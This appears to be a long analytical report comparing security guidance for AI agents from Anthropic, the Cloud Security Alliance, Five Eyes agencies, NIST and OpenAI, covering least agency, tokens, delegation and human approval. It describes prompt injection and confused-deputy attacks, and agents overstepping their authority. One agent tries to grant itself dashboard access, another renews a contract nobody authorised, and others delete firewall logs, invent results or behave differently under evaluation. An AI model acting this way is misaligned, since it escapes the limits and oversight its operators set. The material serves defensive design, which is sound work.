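Anthropic takes the idea of least agency from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). Least agency limits an agent's tools as well as its access. In the guide's examples, a database tool can run only read-only queries, and an agent that summarises email has no permission to send or delete it.

Resilient Cyber describes the idea more broadly as giving an agent the minimum autonomy its task requires. If the agent needs a customer's delivery date, a developer can supply a function that takes an order number and returns the date, instead of letting the agent write its own database queries. Even if the account behind the function can read the whole table, the agent can use the function only to look up delivery dates.

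This narrows the gap between G and T better than a shorter list of permissions can. The support desk could replace "look up a customer" with "look up the customer who wrote the open ticket", a function with no parameter for the model to fill in because the harness would supply the ticket number. Someone could still use ticket 311 to ask for 25 other customers' records, but the agent would have no tool to fetch them.

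The limit holds only if ordinary code enforces it. Resilient Cyber distinguishes hard boundaries, which the surrounding system imposes, from soft ones, which depend on the model following instructions. A system prompt instruction to ask before deleting files is a soft boundary, and prompt injection can defeat it. Anthropic describes language models as "inherently somewhat insecure".

### Impossible or only tedious

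Anthropic proposes judging any control by whether it makes an attack impossible or just tedious. An AI-assisted attacker can repeat a dull step thousands of times, so extra network hops, unusual port numbers and codes sent by text message offer less protection than they once did. When in doubt, a company should remove a capability instead of slowing down its use.

The test suits the permission to export the customer list. If the company removes that permission and the ticketing service enforces the change, a thief with the agent's token can't run the export. A limit of 100 look-ups an hour would only slow him down. With 20,000 customers, he could copy every record in 200 hours, or a little over eight days. For comparison, the thieves in Cloudflare's Salesforce account were active for five days.

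Even so, the rate limit has some value. If a thief can make r look-ups an hour and the company stops him after d hours, he can copy at most r × d records. If the company stops him after two hours, he has 200 records instead of 20,000. Least agency also covers how often an agent may use a tool, so the guide recommends a kind of limit that scores poorly on its own test. The two ideas are compatible if the company uses a rate limit to reduce damage and doesn't rely on it to keep anyone out.

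Howard (2026), in *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, questions the assumption that repeated attempts cost almost nothing. He regularly hits usage limits in his own Claude Code experiments and has to pay to continue, and attackers have budgets too. At a dollar an attempt, 10,000 attempts cost $10,000. That cost might protect a small shop's mailing list, but it wouldn't protect a bank. Howard still thinks the test is the most useful part of the guide.

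Monitoring doesn't fit the test, because an alert responds to something that has already happened and so can't make the first harmful action impossible. According to Black & White Path, every phase of the workflow has to pass the test. Taken literally, that would rule out the eighth phase, measurement. But monitoring determines d, and without it a patient attacker has unlimited time.

Anthropic offers two better measures for monitoring. Dwell time is how long a person takes to notice an anomaly, and coverage is the share of alerts that somebody investigates. Both depend on the system raising an alert. If nothing flags ticket 311, the company could investigate every alert within minutes and still miss the theft. Planting test attacks and counting how many trigger an alert would expose this weakness.

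### Where the critics press

In *Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test* (2026), Dick Hardt, who co-wrote the 2012 OAuth standard on bearer tokens, argues that the guide fails its own test because a short-lived token is still a bearer token. Shortening its life makes theft more tedious, but a thief who acts quickly still succeeds. Hardt would have the agent sign each request, as DPoP does, with a private key that nobody can export. He has a stake in this approach because his draft internet standard, *AAuth Protocol* (2026), uses it.

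The jc-aiwiki notes list expiring tokens among the controls that Anthropic thinks pass the test, so Anthropic and Hardt do disagree. Anthropic's position is sound for tokens that a thief finds some time after they were issued. If the 104 API tokens in Cloudflare's stolen support cases had expired within minutes, they would probably have been useless to the Drift thieves. But Hardt is right about a thief who can reach the place where new tokens arrive. Even a five-minute token would have lasted long enough for the export from Cloudflare.

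His remedy has the same limit as DPoP, because an attacker inside the agent's machine may be able to use the key there. A misled agent will also sign harmful requests itself. Non-exportable keys therefore protect better against copied credentials than against prompt injection.

Hardt also objects that Anthropic's tiers, as he reads them, decide only whether an agent may use a tool and leave the details of the call to a separate check for malformed or suspicious input. He would make those details part of the permission, so that an agent may, for example, move at most $3,000, to one payee, once, before Friday. Broda (2026), in *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents*, calls what the guide lacks "execution authority". Broda praises its treatment of identity, credentials and sandboxing, but thinks the company still has to decide whether each action belongs to the current task.

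He proposes a separate service that issues a short-lived grant for one operation, such as validating invoice 123. Another component, outside the agent, checks the grant, carries out the operation and records why the company allowed it. An agent that delegates work passes on a narrower grant instead of its full authority. For ticket 311, a grant for a single look-up of that ticket's author would have prevented all 25 extra look-ups.

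Anthropic does ask for permissions scoped to each task and, in the guide's Advanced tier, for a decision at every action. The jc-aiwiki notes also mention authorisation checks at each step when several agents work together. These measures could include the details Hardt wants, but a company could adopt them and still check only whether the agent may use the tool.

Single-operation grants also need a description of the task. This is easy when a ticket number identifies the customer, but much harder when an agent is repairing a fault in a large program and it isn't yet clear which files it will need. Someone then has to approve a wider grant, or approve new ones as the work proceeds.

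Howard's main complaint is that the guide has no named authors or references. He also finds errors. The guide traces zero trust to a 1994 doctoral thesis and then jumps to NIST's 2020 publication, leaving out John Kindervag, who coined and popularised the zero-trust model at the research firm Forrester in 2010. It also claims that all US federal agencies must adopt zero trust by 2027. According to Howard, no single deadline covers every agency, because civilian agencies had to meet a first set of objectives by 2024 and the Department of Defense requires 91 specific activities by 2027.

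Most of the controls don't depend on Anthropic's authority, which is the best reply to Howard's complaint. Short-lived credentials and denial by default are established practices that an engineer can look up elsewhere and test. Howard calls the security content competent and reports that Sean Connelly, a co-author of the NIST publication, recommended the guide. His complaint is stronger for claims that are harder to test. For example, Black & White Path repeats the claim that some direct prompt injections succeed up to 100 per cent of the time, but the meaning of that figure depends on which models and attacks the researchers used.

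In *Anthropic AI Security Framework is a Start but Fails to Deliver*, Rosenquist lists a dozen problems he thinks the guide leaves open. They include malicious insiders, hidden dependence on other companies, cost, incompatible products and controls that will probably be out of date by the time a company has installed them. The guide addresses several of these more than he suggests. The second phase of the workflow covers suppliers, narrow permissions limit insiders as well as outsiders, and Anthropic expects its tiers to change. His objections about cost and speed are harder to answer. Resilient Cyber, which is sympathetic to the guide, observes that most organisations are still in the early stages of zero trust for their human users.

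A note at the bottom of Rosenquist's page describes the guide as implementation guidance and a classification of controls, but not an assurance framework. The note also calls for independent experts to map the controls to existing standards and for testers to attack them. Anthropic also offers the guide for companies' own evaluation and "not as legal, compliance, or security assurance". A company can use the tiers to plan its controls, but citing a tier doesn't show a customer or regulator that those controls worked.

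### Autonomy that an agent earns

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published *The Agentic Trust Framework* in February 2026. Unlike Anthropic's guide, it is organized around five questions about every agent: who it is, what it is doing, what data it takes in and gives out, where it can go, and what happens if it goes wrong. The answers lead to controls much like Anthropic's, including an emergency stop that works in under a second. The framework also adds a system of promotion, in which an agent starts with little autonomy and gains more as its record grows.

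| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Main evidence for promotion to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read data and report | Oversee it continuously | None, as this is the starting level |
| Junior | Recommend actions, and carry them out after approval | Approve every action | 2 weeks as an Intern, availability above 99% |
| Senior | Carry out approved kinds of action, then notify people | Review notifications | 4 weeks as a Junior, accuracy above 95%, availability above 99.5%, penetration test |
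| Principal | Act independently within one domain | Set strategy and handle unusual cases | 8 weeks as a Senior, accuracy above 99%, availability above 99.9%, adversarial test |

An agent must pass five gates at each promotion: performance, a security review, demonstrated business value, no critical incidents at its current level, and formal approval. The agent's technical and business owners must approve promotion to Junior. For Senior, the security team must also approve, and for Principal, so must a risk committee. Before promoting an agent to Senior or Principal, the company must also have found the root causes of earlier incidents and verified the fixes. Any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal.

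These thresholds are unusually specific, so their practical effect can be calculated. On a support desk with 500 tickets a day, an agent that is 95 per cent accurate makes 25 mistakes a day, and one that is 99 per cent accurate makes 5. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the mistakes are. A clumsy reply matters less than sending a customer's address to a stranger, but both count equally in a single accuracy figure.

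Eight weeks without a critical incident is also a short record. If such incidents happened at random, once every 19 days on average, an agent would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through eight weeks without one. Attacks aren't random, though, and an attacker may not look for the agent until it can issue refunds.

The evidence for accuracy has a weakness too. The Alliance's description of the Junior level measures accuracy by how many recommendations people accept, but it also lists approval fatigue as one of the main risks at that level. A tired reviewer who accepts everything would give the agent a perfect score. A company could check for this by adding deliberately bad recommendations to the queue and counting how many the reviewer rejects.

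The order of the security tests is another concern. A Senior agent acts before anyone approves the specific action, and the Alliance's examples include processing customer refunds. The framework requires a penetration test for Senior agents but doesn't require adversarial testing until an agent is about to become a Principal. Unless the penetration test includes hostile text, a company could let an agent pay refunds without ever testing it for prompt injection. Requiring the adversarial test before promotion to Senior would fix this.

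Anthropic's tiers describe how strong an organisation's controls are, while the Alliance's levels describe how far the organisation trusts one agent on the basis of its past work. A bank with hardware keys and replayable records would still start a new agent as an Intern under the Alliance's scheme. A small company's agent might have worked for a year without a fault while using a permanent API key stored in a configuration file, and its record would be no protection if someone stole the key.

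The Alliance partly connects the two by recommending stronger controls for higher levels. A simple list of permitted resources is enough for an Intern or a Junior. A Senior needs role-based policies and anomaly detection, and a Principal needs policies written as code that the company can test and audit.

The earlier condition, G(t) ⊆ G(0), requires that an agent's access never grow beyond its starting point, but promotion deliberately expands it. The auditor should therefore treat each promotion as a new provisioning and compare later access with what the company approved on that date. The agent's record may also need to start over if the company replaces its model or gives it a new tool, because the eight weeks of good performance came from the earlier setup. None of the five gates, as the Alliance describes them, restarts the evaluation period after such a change.

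An outside auditor could check more of this process than of an ordinary permissions list, because each promotion should leave dated approvals, test reports and incident reviews to compare with the agent's logs. But the company produces nearly all of that material itself, and demotion depends on someone noticing the incident. The Alliance's only example is an unnamed healthcare IT team whose agent was promoted from Intern to Junior after two weeks. People approved more than 95 per cent of its recommendations without changes. The account ends before the agent acts without approval, so it provides no evidence about the two levels where mistakes would be hardest to catch in time.

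## Government guidance from the Five Eyes agencies and NIST

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026, is more cautious than Anthropic's guide from the same month. It was written by six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The two American agencies are CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA).

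The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer. Taken literally, the advice on low-risk and non-sensitive tasks would probably rule out the hypothetical support agent, which reads customers' records all day. But the agencies also explain how several agents and a person should jointly approve "high stakes actions", which an organisation following that advice would never give to an agent. The agencies may expect many organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than they recommend, and the guidance is not binding.

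### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario. In the privilege scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents begin to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts, and the audit log looks normal because a trusted agent made every change. This is the "confused deputy" problem from Anthropic's guide, with a compromised tool in place of the weaker agent.

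The design and configuration scenario closely resembles the support desk. An agent that sorts customer tickets uses a third-party scheduling component that nobody reviewed properly. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on permission decisions stored earlier. The attacker reaches account-management functions, then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions at every request might have protected the account functions, and stronger separation between the agents could have protected the refunds.

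Behaviour covers agents that act in ways nobody intended, including by deceiving people or exploiting loopholes. An agent told to maximise uptime might switch off security updates because they require reboots. In the main scenario, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group. This is at least as much a privilege problem as a behaviour problem. A team that treats it as a behaviour problem may spend weeks on training and tests when it could remove the agent's write access to the log folder and confirm in a minute that deletion fails.

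Structural risks come from the connections between agents. In the agencies' scenario, a small planning fault makes agents pass vague subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. Agents are also more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so an attacker may only need to describe a tool persuasively to get agents to use it.

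Accountability risks arise when something goes wrong and nobody can tell why. A mistaken payment, for example, may have passed through planning, retrieval and execution agents, each with its own log. The logs can be long, repetitive and hard to search, and rerunning the same prompt may produce a different action.

### Advice by stage

The advice covers four stages: design, development, deployment and operation. The design and development advice is mainly for companies that build or sell agents, while the deployment and operation advice is also for the organisations that run them.

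At the design stage, a developer gives each agent its own cryptographic identity and enters it in a registry of trusted agents. The system refuses any agent or key that is missing from the registry, and periodic checks compare the registry with the running agents. During development, the developer tests the agent and adds filters for prompt injection, logging and a way to return to an earlier version.

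In their development advice, the agencies recommend an approved list of third-party tools and versions, and refer buyers to CISA's advice on the software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a product. They also set some of their strictest limits on agents under the same heading. Agents may not change their own privileges, and delegation needs an expiry timer and a record of who granted what. Buyers should ask about these features early, because an operator can't easily add a record of grants to a product built without one.

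### Deployment beside operation

Deployment and operation correspond roughly to granting access and showing that the limits hold. On five points, the agencies recommend the following:

| | When deploying an agent | While operating it |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Continuous authentication at runtime | A fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call, just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions, attestation that the agent runs unmodified code |
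| Policy decisions | A central policy decision point for each action | A central policy decision point that checks identity and authorisation for each request |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection, continuous evaluation, no write access to logs for agents | Logs of prompts, tool calls, memory, reasoning, actions and privilege changes, with automatic alerts or pauses |
| Human approval | The agent stops and asks a person when a situation is uncertain | Approval before high-impact actions, on criteria that designers or operators set, and before anyone deletes logs |
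| Reversibility | Withdrawal of autonomy and access after failures | Classification of actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, with safeguards to match |

The deployment advice covers authentication and policy decisions in one sentence, under the heading of governance. The practices below it concern policies, legal responsibility and staff training. The operation advice describes the mechanism. It calls for a decision at each request, which avoids the ambiguity about sessions in NIST's zero-trust architecture.

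The fresh proof of identity applies only to "privileged" calls, a term the agencies don't define. If refunds count as privileged but look-ups don't, the stray look-ups for ticket 311 would need no such proof. The policy decision point would still check them, but to identify them as stray it would need information about which ticket was open, as in Anthropic's Advanced tier.

The agencies also recommend that operators compare an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts, and use cryptographic checks to detect changes to its task definition. These two recommendations come closer to addressing the problem, and both require a written T. The agencies don't specify how detailed T should be, and a baseline as loose as "answer customers' tickets" might not exclude what the agent did with ticket 311.

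The list of actions that call for a human checkpoint is too broad. It includes system resets, the deletion of critical records and "network egress", meaning data leaving the organisation's network. Read strictly, the list would require a person to check all 500 of the support agent's daily replies, because they go through a ticketing service outside the company.

The guidance gives the least detail on reversibility. The agencies want organisations to prioritise it over efficiency, and their design advice calls for a way to reverse an agent's work after a task, but they don't explain how to build one. Restoring an earlier version of an agent changes what the agent does next but can't recall an email or payment it has already sent. An operator would have to identify the actions that can't be undone and hold them back, for example by delaying every refund for an hour.

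### Evidence that the controls work

The agencies tell organisations to establish "ongoing visibility and assurance", and several of their recommendations would produce evidence. They recommend that operators run penetration tests and red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker, and regularly assess whether the agent can get past its safeguards. They also recommend outside reviews of highly privileged systems and the use of several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

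The agencies don't set a pass mark, a minimum testing period or a format for reporting the results, so an organisation could test its agent once a year, keep the report to itself and still claim to follow the advice.

The agencies acknowledge that some tests can prove little. Evaluation results may change with small differences in wording, and the methods only partly reproduce real conditions. They say these gaps make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". Agents may also behave differently when they are being evaluated.

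This pessimism applies less to the policy decision point, which testers can probe with forbidden requests as they would any other gateway. An operator who follows the guidance will therefore have better evidence about what the agent can access than about how it behaves.

The guidance alone does little for outsiders. Denying agents write access to the logs stops a misled agent from erasing its traces, but an administrator could still erase them. The agencies encourage organisations to share evaluation findings but don't propose giving customers or regulators access to the underlying records.

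### NIST begins with identity

NIST has taken on the narrower problem of how a service can know which agent is calling and on whose behalf. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which demonstrates security standards with commercial products, proposed a project in February 2026. In the concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the center asked how AI agents differ from other software agents, what information an organisation needs to identify one, and which standards it would have to adapt. The project excludes language models used alone and systems that only retrieve documents for a model, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*.

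Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, counted around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached. He also said that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when the centre starts this kind of work. The community disagreed about whether to adapt existing standards or replace them, but more people preferred to adapt them.

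In August, Galluzzo and his colleague Bill Fisher described what they had learned in a blog post, NIST's *Back to the Future*. They identified five bad practices:

- People give agents their own passwords.
- Developers equip agents with permanent keys and long-lived tokens.
- Administrators grant permissions that are too broad.
- Users run agents on their own computers under their own accounts.
- Organisations rely too heavily on human approval.

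Fisher and Galluzzo say that none of this is new to identity specialists. They argue that agents make old mistakes more damaging, because an agent with broad access can try many routes to a goal very quickly and may find forgotten credentials on the way. For the first four problems, they mostly recommend existing standards, such as OAuth and DPoP, but they also mention newer ones that could narrow an agent's authority. Rich Authorization Requests let an application request permission for specific actions instead of a broad permission. Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of calls, so that each delegation can reduce the authority it passes on.

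Several readers replied that identity is not enough. One pointed out that once authorised, an agent may switch tools, delegate or find another path to its goal. An organisation could then recognise every identity and validate every permission, but no longer know whether the work falls under the original authority. Another reader objected that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. The comments are anonymous and offer no data, but they accurately describe the gap between G and T.

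A September 2026 executive order then required federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (SI), so NIST's project page is now titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It covers the same kind of software as before.

### The ten tenets

On 27 October, Booth (2026) set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, written with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes the protections the principles provide together but doesn't number them. The table follows that description, so its rows don't match the ten principles one for one. The right-hand column is an interpretation.

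| Protection | Grant, running agent or record? |
|---|---|
| Each agent has its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for | Grant |
| The organisation can trace an agent to whoever launched it | Grant and record |
| A person or system delegates authority to the agent | Grant, and again if the agent passes work on |
| Access is minimal | Grant |
| Access is temporary and revocable | Grant for the expiry date, running agent for revocation |
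| People become involved when the stakes rise | Running agent |
| What the agent may do stays separate from what it decides to try | Running agent, under rules set at the grant |
| Access decisions are deterministic | Running agent |
| A tamper-evident trail, which the agent can't alter, records its actions | Record |

Much of the discussion is about granting permissions to the agent, as one would expect from identity specialists. An outsider investigating later would rely mostly on the audit trail and on the link between the agent and whoever launched it.

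Organisations apply the tenets according to the risk of an agent's transactions, its environment and the tools it can use. This flexibility is sensible, since a meeting scheduler doesn't need the same controls as a payments agent. It also means an auditor has to judge the organisation's risk assessment before deciding whether a missing control is a fault.

### Stopping a confused deputy

According to Biometric Update, NIST addresses the confused deputy problem by combining delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic access decisions. The case of the insider who asked the update agent to delete firewall logs shows why all four are needed.

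With delegation, the request carries the insider's identity as well as the agent's. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the company KloudStax, recommends this for agents that work for one person in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). The agent can then do only what both of them may do. If G_agent and G_user are the actions that each may take, the permitted actions are

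G_agent ∩ G_user.

The agent may delete the logs but the insider may not, so the service refuses.

If a senior administrator who may delete logs instead asks the agent to read a web page containing the same instruction, delegation doesn't help, because both the administrator and the agent have permission to delete them. Least privilege would prevent the deletion, provided that the agent's role for installing patches never included deleting logs.

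An attacker could also use the web page to tell the agent to give itself the missing permission. Policy separation prevents this by keeping the rules where the model can't change them. Agents may also try this without an attacker. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes one company's test, in which a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that a deadline was near. The agent was supposed to file an access request, but it tried to grant the access directly.

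A deterministic decision gives the same answer whenever the request, the rules and the relevant facts are the same. If a language model judged requests instead, an attacker could keep rewording a forbidden one. If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one approval in 100 attempts would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). The Five Eyes agencies recommend using a second agent to check new tasks against policy. This can be a useful extra check, but it has the same weakness if it is the only safeguard.

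Even the full combination can allow an action the user didn't request. An administrator might ask the agent to patch the test machines, and instructions on a hostile web page might cause it to patch the live servers too. If the administrator and the agent are both permitted to patch live servers, a deterministic rule will allow this every time, so the permission has to include the task.

The article about the dashboard shows how this could work for a hypothetical employee, Emily, who needs to view one dashboard. She confirms exactly what the agent will submit, and the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the single permitted action. The system then accepts one matching request, and the authority expires if unused. For a riskier request, Emily would have to confirm with something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey.

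Ticket 311 raises a different problem, because no employee made the request. Thakker would run a ticket-sorting agent under its own identity, since it works for the business as a whole, so there is no G_user to intersect with. The company could treat the customer who wrote the ticket as the user. She is allowed to see only her own record, so the service would refuse all 25 extra look-ups. The harness would have to attach her identity, because a misled model might attach someone else's.

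A company can also create a confused deputy while trying to protect its credentials. It might install a proxy that adds the credential to each outgoing request, so that the agent never holds it. This makes the credential harder to steal, but a proxy that adds it to any request will also add it to requests from a misled agent. Thakker therefore recommends a separate identity for each agent behind the proxy, least privilege, and a list of permitted destinations.

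### Standards that aren't ready

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. Judging by Fisher and Galluzzo's August post, part of the difficulty is that work on linking consumers' agents to their users is at an early stage, and there may be no standard for deciding how often an agent should ask a person for approval.

Closing the gap is the purpose of the NCCoE project. Its final product will be a practice guide in NIST's SP 1800 series, with example implementations and details of how the centre built them. In September, the centre outlined a demonstration in DevSecOps, an approach that builds security checks into software development, as FedScoop reports. The project page gives the status as "Soliciting Comments", and NIST now reviews feedback on a rolling basis. (Incident response is separate: NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for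 it on 16 October, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.)

Organisations can already use the tenets as design goals. But without the guide, an auditor has no worked example from NIST to compare a system with, and two vendors could both claim to follow the tenets while building quite different systems.

### Listing what agents can reach

The Five Eyes registry and NIST's separate agent identities both work only if an organisation can find its agents. Fisher and Galluzzo admit that agents running on employees' own computers make a central list hard to keep. If such an agent uses the employee's login, the rule against unregistered agents is never applied, because the server identifies it as a registered person.

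Short-lived agents are also easy to miss. If a security team compares the registry with the running agents once a week, an agent that exists for ten minutes has only about a one in a thousand chance of running at the time of the check. The organisation could instead refuse to issue a credential until someone registers the agent. The registry would then include every agent with its own credential, but not agents that use borrowed logins.

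A complete list of agents would also not show what each one can access. The support agent might be one line in a registry, but its role has 40 permissions, and each tool may run under an account with more. Someone would have to collect this information from every connected service and update it whenever a role changed. Neither the Five Eyes agencies nor Fisher and Galluzzo estimate how much work this would take or name an organisation that has finished it.

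According to MeriTalk, Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), told a conference that the department's zero-trust work had helped it prepare for AI. That work includes defining access privileges, vetting AI tools and monitoring the network continuously. An agency that hasn't finished this work for its human users will struggle to do it for agents. It could still begin with the agents that can move money, delete records or send data outside the agency, where a missing control would matter most.

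### A person in the loop

At the same conference, on 21 October 2026, Rojas doubted that agencies facing cutbacks and limited contract support could keep a person involved at every step. He would let the tools do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring as safeguards. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed, saying that "[the] human has always to be in the loop".

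The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because Phogat's phrase could mean approving every action or supervising the work as a whole. Approving every action would be impractical on the support desk. At 30 seconds per decision, approving the day's 3,000 calls would take 25 hours, or more than three people's working days. Approving only the 500 replies would take a little over four hours.

So many approvals would not be good evidence either, given the approval fatigue that the Cloud Security Alliance describes. Fisher and Galluzzo compare this fatigue with attacks that send login prompts until the victim approves one without thinking.

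Rojas's approach also has a weakness, because a report may arrive after the damage is done. The Five Eyes agencies concede that agents can outpace human monitoring. Felipe Fernandez of the security vendor Fortinet Federal told the conference that the employees responsible for an agent need a "kill switch". A switch would prevent further payments, but it couldn't reverse any the agent had already made.

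The Five Eyes advice to require human approval only for high-impact actions is more workable than the extreme version of either Phogat's or Rojas's position. Designers or operators choose those actions in advance, so the agent can't decide for itself that an action is too minor to need approval. A person would still approve actions where mistakes could do serious harm, as Phogat wants, and routine work could be left to monitoring, as Rojas wants.

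Fisher and Galluzzo also point to "flight plans" for an agent's actions, which a person approves. For a software repair, an engineer might approve a list of files and commands, and the harness could block everything else. An auditor could then compare the log with a written version of T approved on a known date. But as with Broda's single-operation grants, the engineer may have to approve new plans as the work proceeds, and she may stop reading them after ten in an afternoon.

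## Authority limited to one task in OpenAI's enterprise guide

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for corporate security teams, gives the example of an agent that processes invoices. The agent discovers that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and it tries to pay for a renewal so that it can keep processing invoices. If the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the payment limit, the payment passes every technical check.

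However, a renewal is a contract, and nobody gave the agent authority to sign one. An employee would probably recognise the new commitment and ask a manager. Conventional payment software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals. But the agent may decide the renewal helps with its task and go ahead. In the earlier notation, the payment is in G but outside T.

OpenAI recommends granting an agent authority for one task at a time and requiring separate approval for any new commitment. For example, the agent can process routine invoices, but a person must approve a renewal.

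### The life of one task

An administrator still registers the agent and sets the outer limits of its access. After that, the company makes a series of smaller decisions as the agent works:

1. Before a task starts, the company verifies the agent and its runtime, the software that is running it.
2. It creates a task token, which identifies the runtime and the person or system that asked for the work. The token can also state the task's purpose and scope.
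3. The harness exchanges the task token for narrower, short-lived credentials, each for a specific resource and action.
4. When the agent attempts a consequential action, a policy decision point outside the model compares it with the task's scope, the current policy and any approval the action needs. Consequential actions include production changes, transfers of sensitive data and significant payments.
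5. When the task ends, the temporary authority expires and the company reviews any lasting effects, such as a changed vendor record.

The renewal would come up at the fourth step, where OpenAI wants the agent to pause and request a new grant. The grant should have a time limit and not permanently widen the agent's access.

A credential broker can issue the tokens in the third step. This trusted service stores the company's long-lived secrets and gives out short-lived tokens in their place. The secrets never appear in the model's input, so a prompt injection can't make the model reveal them.

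An update may give an agent's read-only connector a function for changing records. OpenAI advises companies to block the new function until the connector's owner has reviewed it. This prevents one way G can grow without anyone deciding to expand it.

### A chain of two agents

To verify a runtime, a company needs a way to identify software without giving it a password. One option is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes as mature and widely deployed. SPIFFE gives each workload (a running program or service) an identifier made up of the organisation's trust domain and a path, such as "finance/invoice-agent".

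A SPIFFE system collects facts about the workload and its surroundings and checks them against the company's policy. If they match, it issues a short-lived credential. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a commercial system that works this way. That system checks properties the workload can't choose, such as where it runs and under which service account, and its credentials expire within minutes.

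The credential proves which workload is calling, but not whose task it is doing. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to add that information. A program sends a "subject token" for the person it is working for to the authorisation server, which issues tokens. It can also send an "actor token" for itself. The server checks what it receives and returns a new token, which can name both the person and the program.

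Suppose Dana, an accounts clerk at a hypothetical company, asks the invoice agent to pay invoice 4471. The invoice agent asks a second agent, the records agent, to check the purchase order. The tokens could look like this:

| Token | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actor | Accepted by | Permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task token | Dana | Invoice agent | None | Authorisation server | Exchanges needed to pay invoice 4471 |
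| Request for a check | Dana | Invoice agent | None | Records agent | A check of one purchase order |
| Database access | Dana | Records agent | Invoice agent | Purchasing database | Reading that purchase order |
| Payment | Dana | Invoice agent | None | Payments service | One payment for invoice 4471 |

The invoice agent exchanges the task token for one that only the records agent accepts. The records agent then exchanges that token for a database token, using its own credential as the actor token. After confirming the purchase order, the invoice agent uses the task token again to obtain the payment token. Someone who stole the database token could read one purchase order but couldn't pay anyone.

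If the records agent left out the actor token, the new token would name only Dana. The database would treat the request as hers, which would recreate the problem of letting an agent use an employee's account.

The exchange does not automatically make a token narrower either. Jones and colleagues leave that to the authorisation server's policy. A careless request can also include too much access, because every permission in it applies to every service in it. If the invoice agent asked for "read" and "write" access to the purchasing database and the payments service in one request, it would be asking to change purchase orders as well as read them. Making a separate request for each service avoids this.

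The standard also requires a service, here the database, to base its decision on the token's main contents and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors in the chain as information only. If someone discovers that an attacker controls the invoice agent, the database still can't use that agent's name in the token as a reason to refuse the records agent. Khan and Syed want such a discovery to restrict agents further down the chain, but their model relies on a separate, trusted record of who delegated to whom.

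### Unsettled standards

Kasselman and his co-authors, one of whom works at OpenAI, wrote their July draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. By 9 September, a working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, so OpenAI's guide is out of date in listing it as an individual draft. The new version is still a working document and could change.

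The draft combines existing standards and doesn't define new protocols, but some of those standards are incomplete. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that token exchange has no common rules for preserving and validating a chain of actors over several exchanges. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that different types of token also have no consistent way to represent who is acting for whom. Dana's company could agree on its own format, but a supplier's system might not understand it.

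Engineers also disagree about whether an agent is a workload. At an IETF meeting in July, one participant opposed adopting the draft at that stage because he thought it blurred the definitions of agent and workload. Another asked whether an agent with only an ID and a secret counts as a workload. The question matters in practice because, according to Red Hat, agents often use just an ID and a secret to get their tokens.

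At the same meeting, Karthik Rampalli described systems in which an agent creates sub-agents that use its credentials, so their requests appear to come from the original agent. In Dana's case, the database log would show the invoice agent but not the records agent. Another participant asked how agents could share a credential that requires proof of a private key. Such credentials would make casual sharing harder, unless the agents also shared the key.

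### Three measures of possible harm

OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing agents and deciding where a company needs stronger controls:

- **Reachable surface:** the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact.
- **Effective blast radius:** the harm that remains possible after the company has enforced its controls.
- **Maximum completed effect:** the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision.

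The guide applies them to an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. The table compares three versions of that agent at a company with 20,000 customers.

| Setup | Reachable surface | Maximum completed effect | Effective blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
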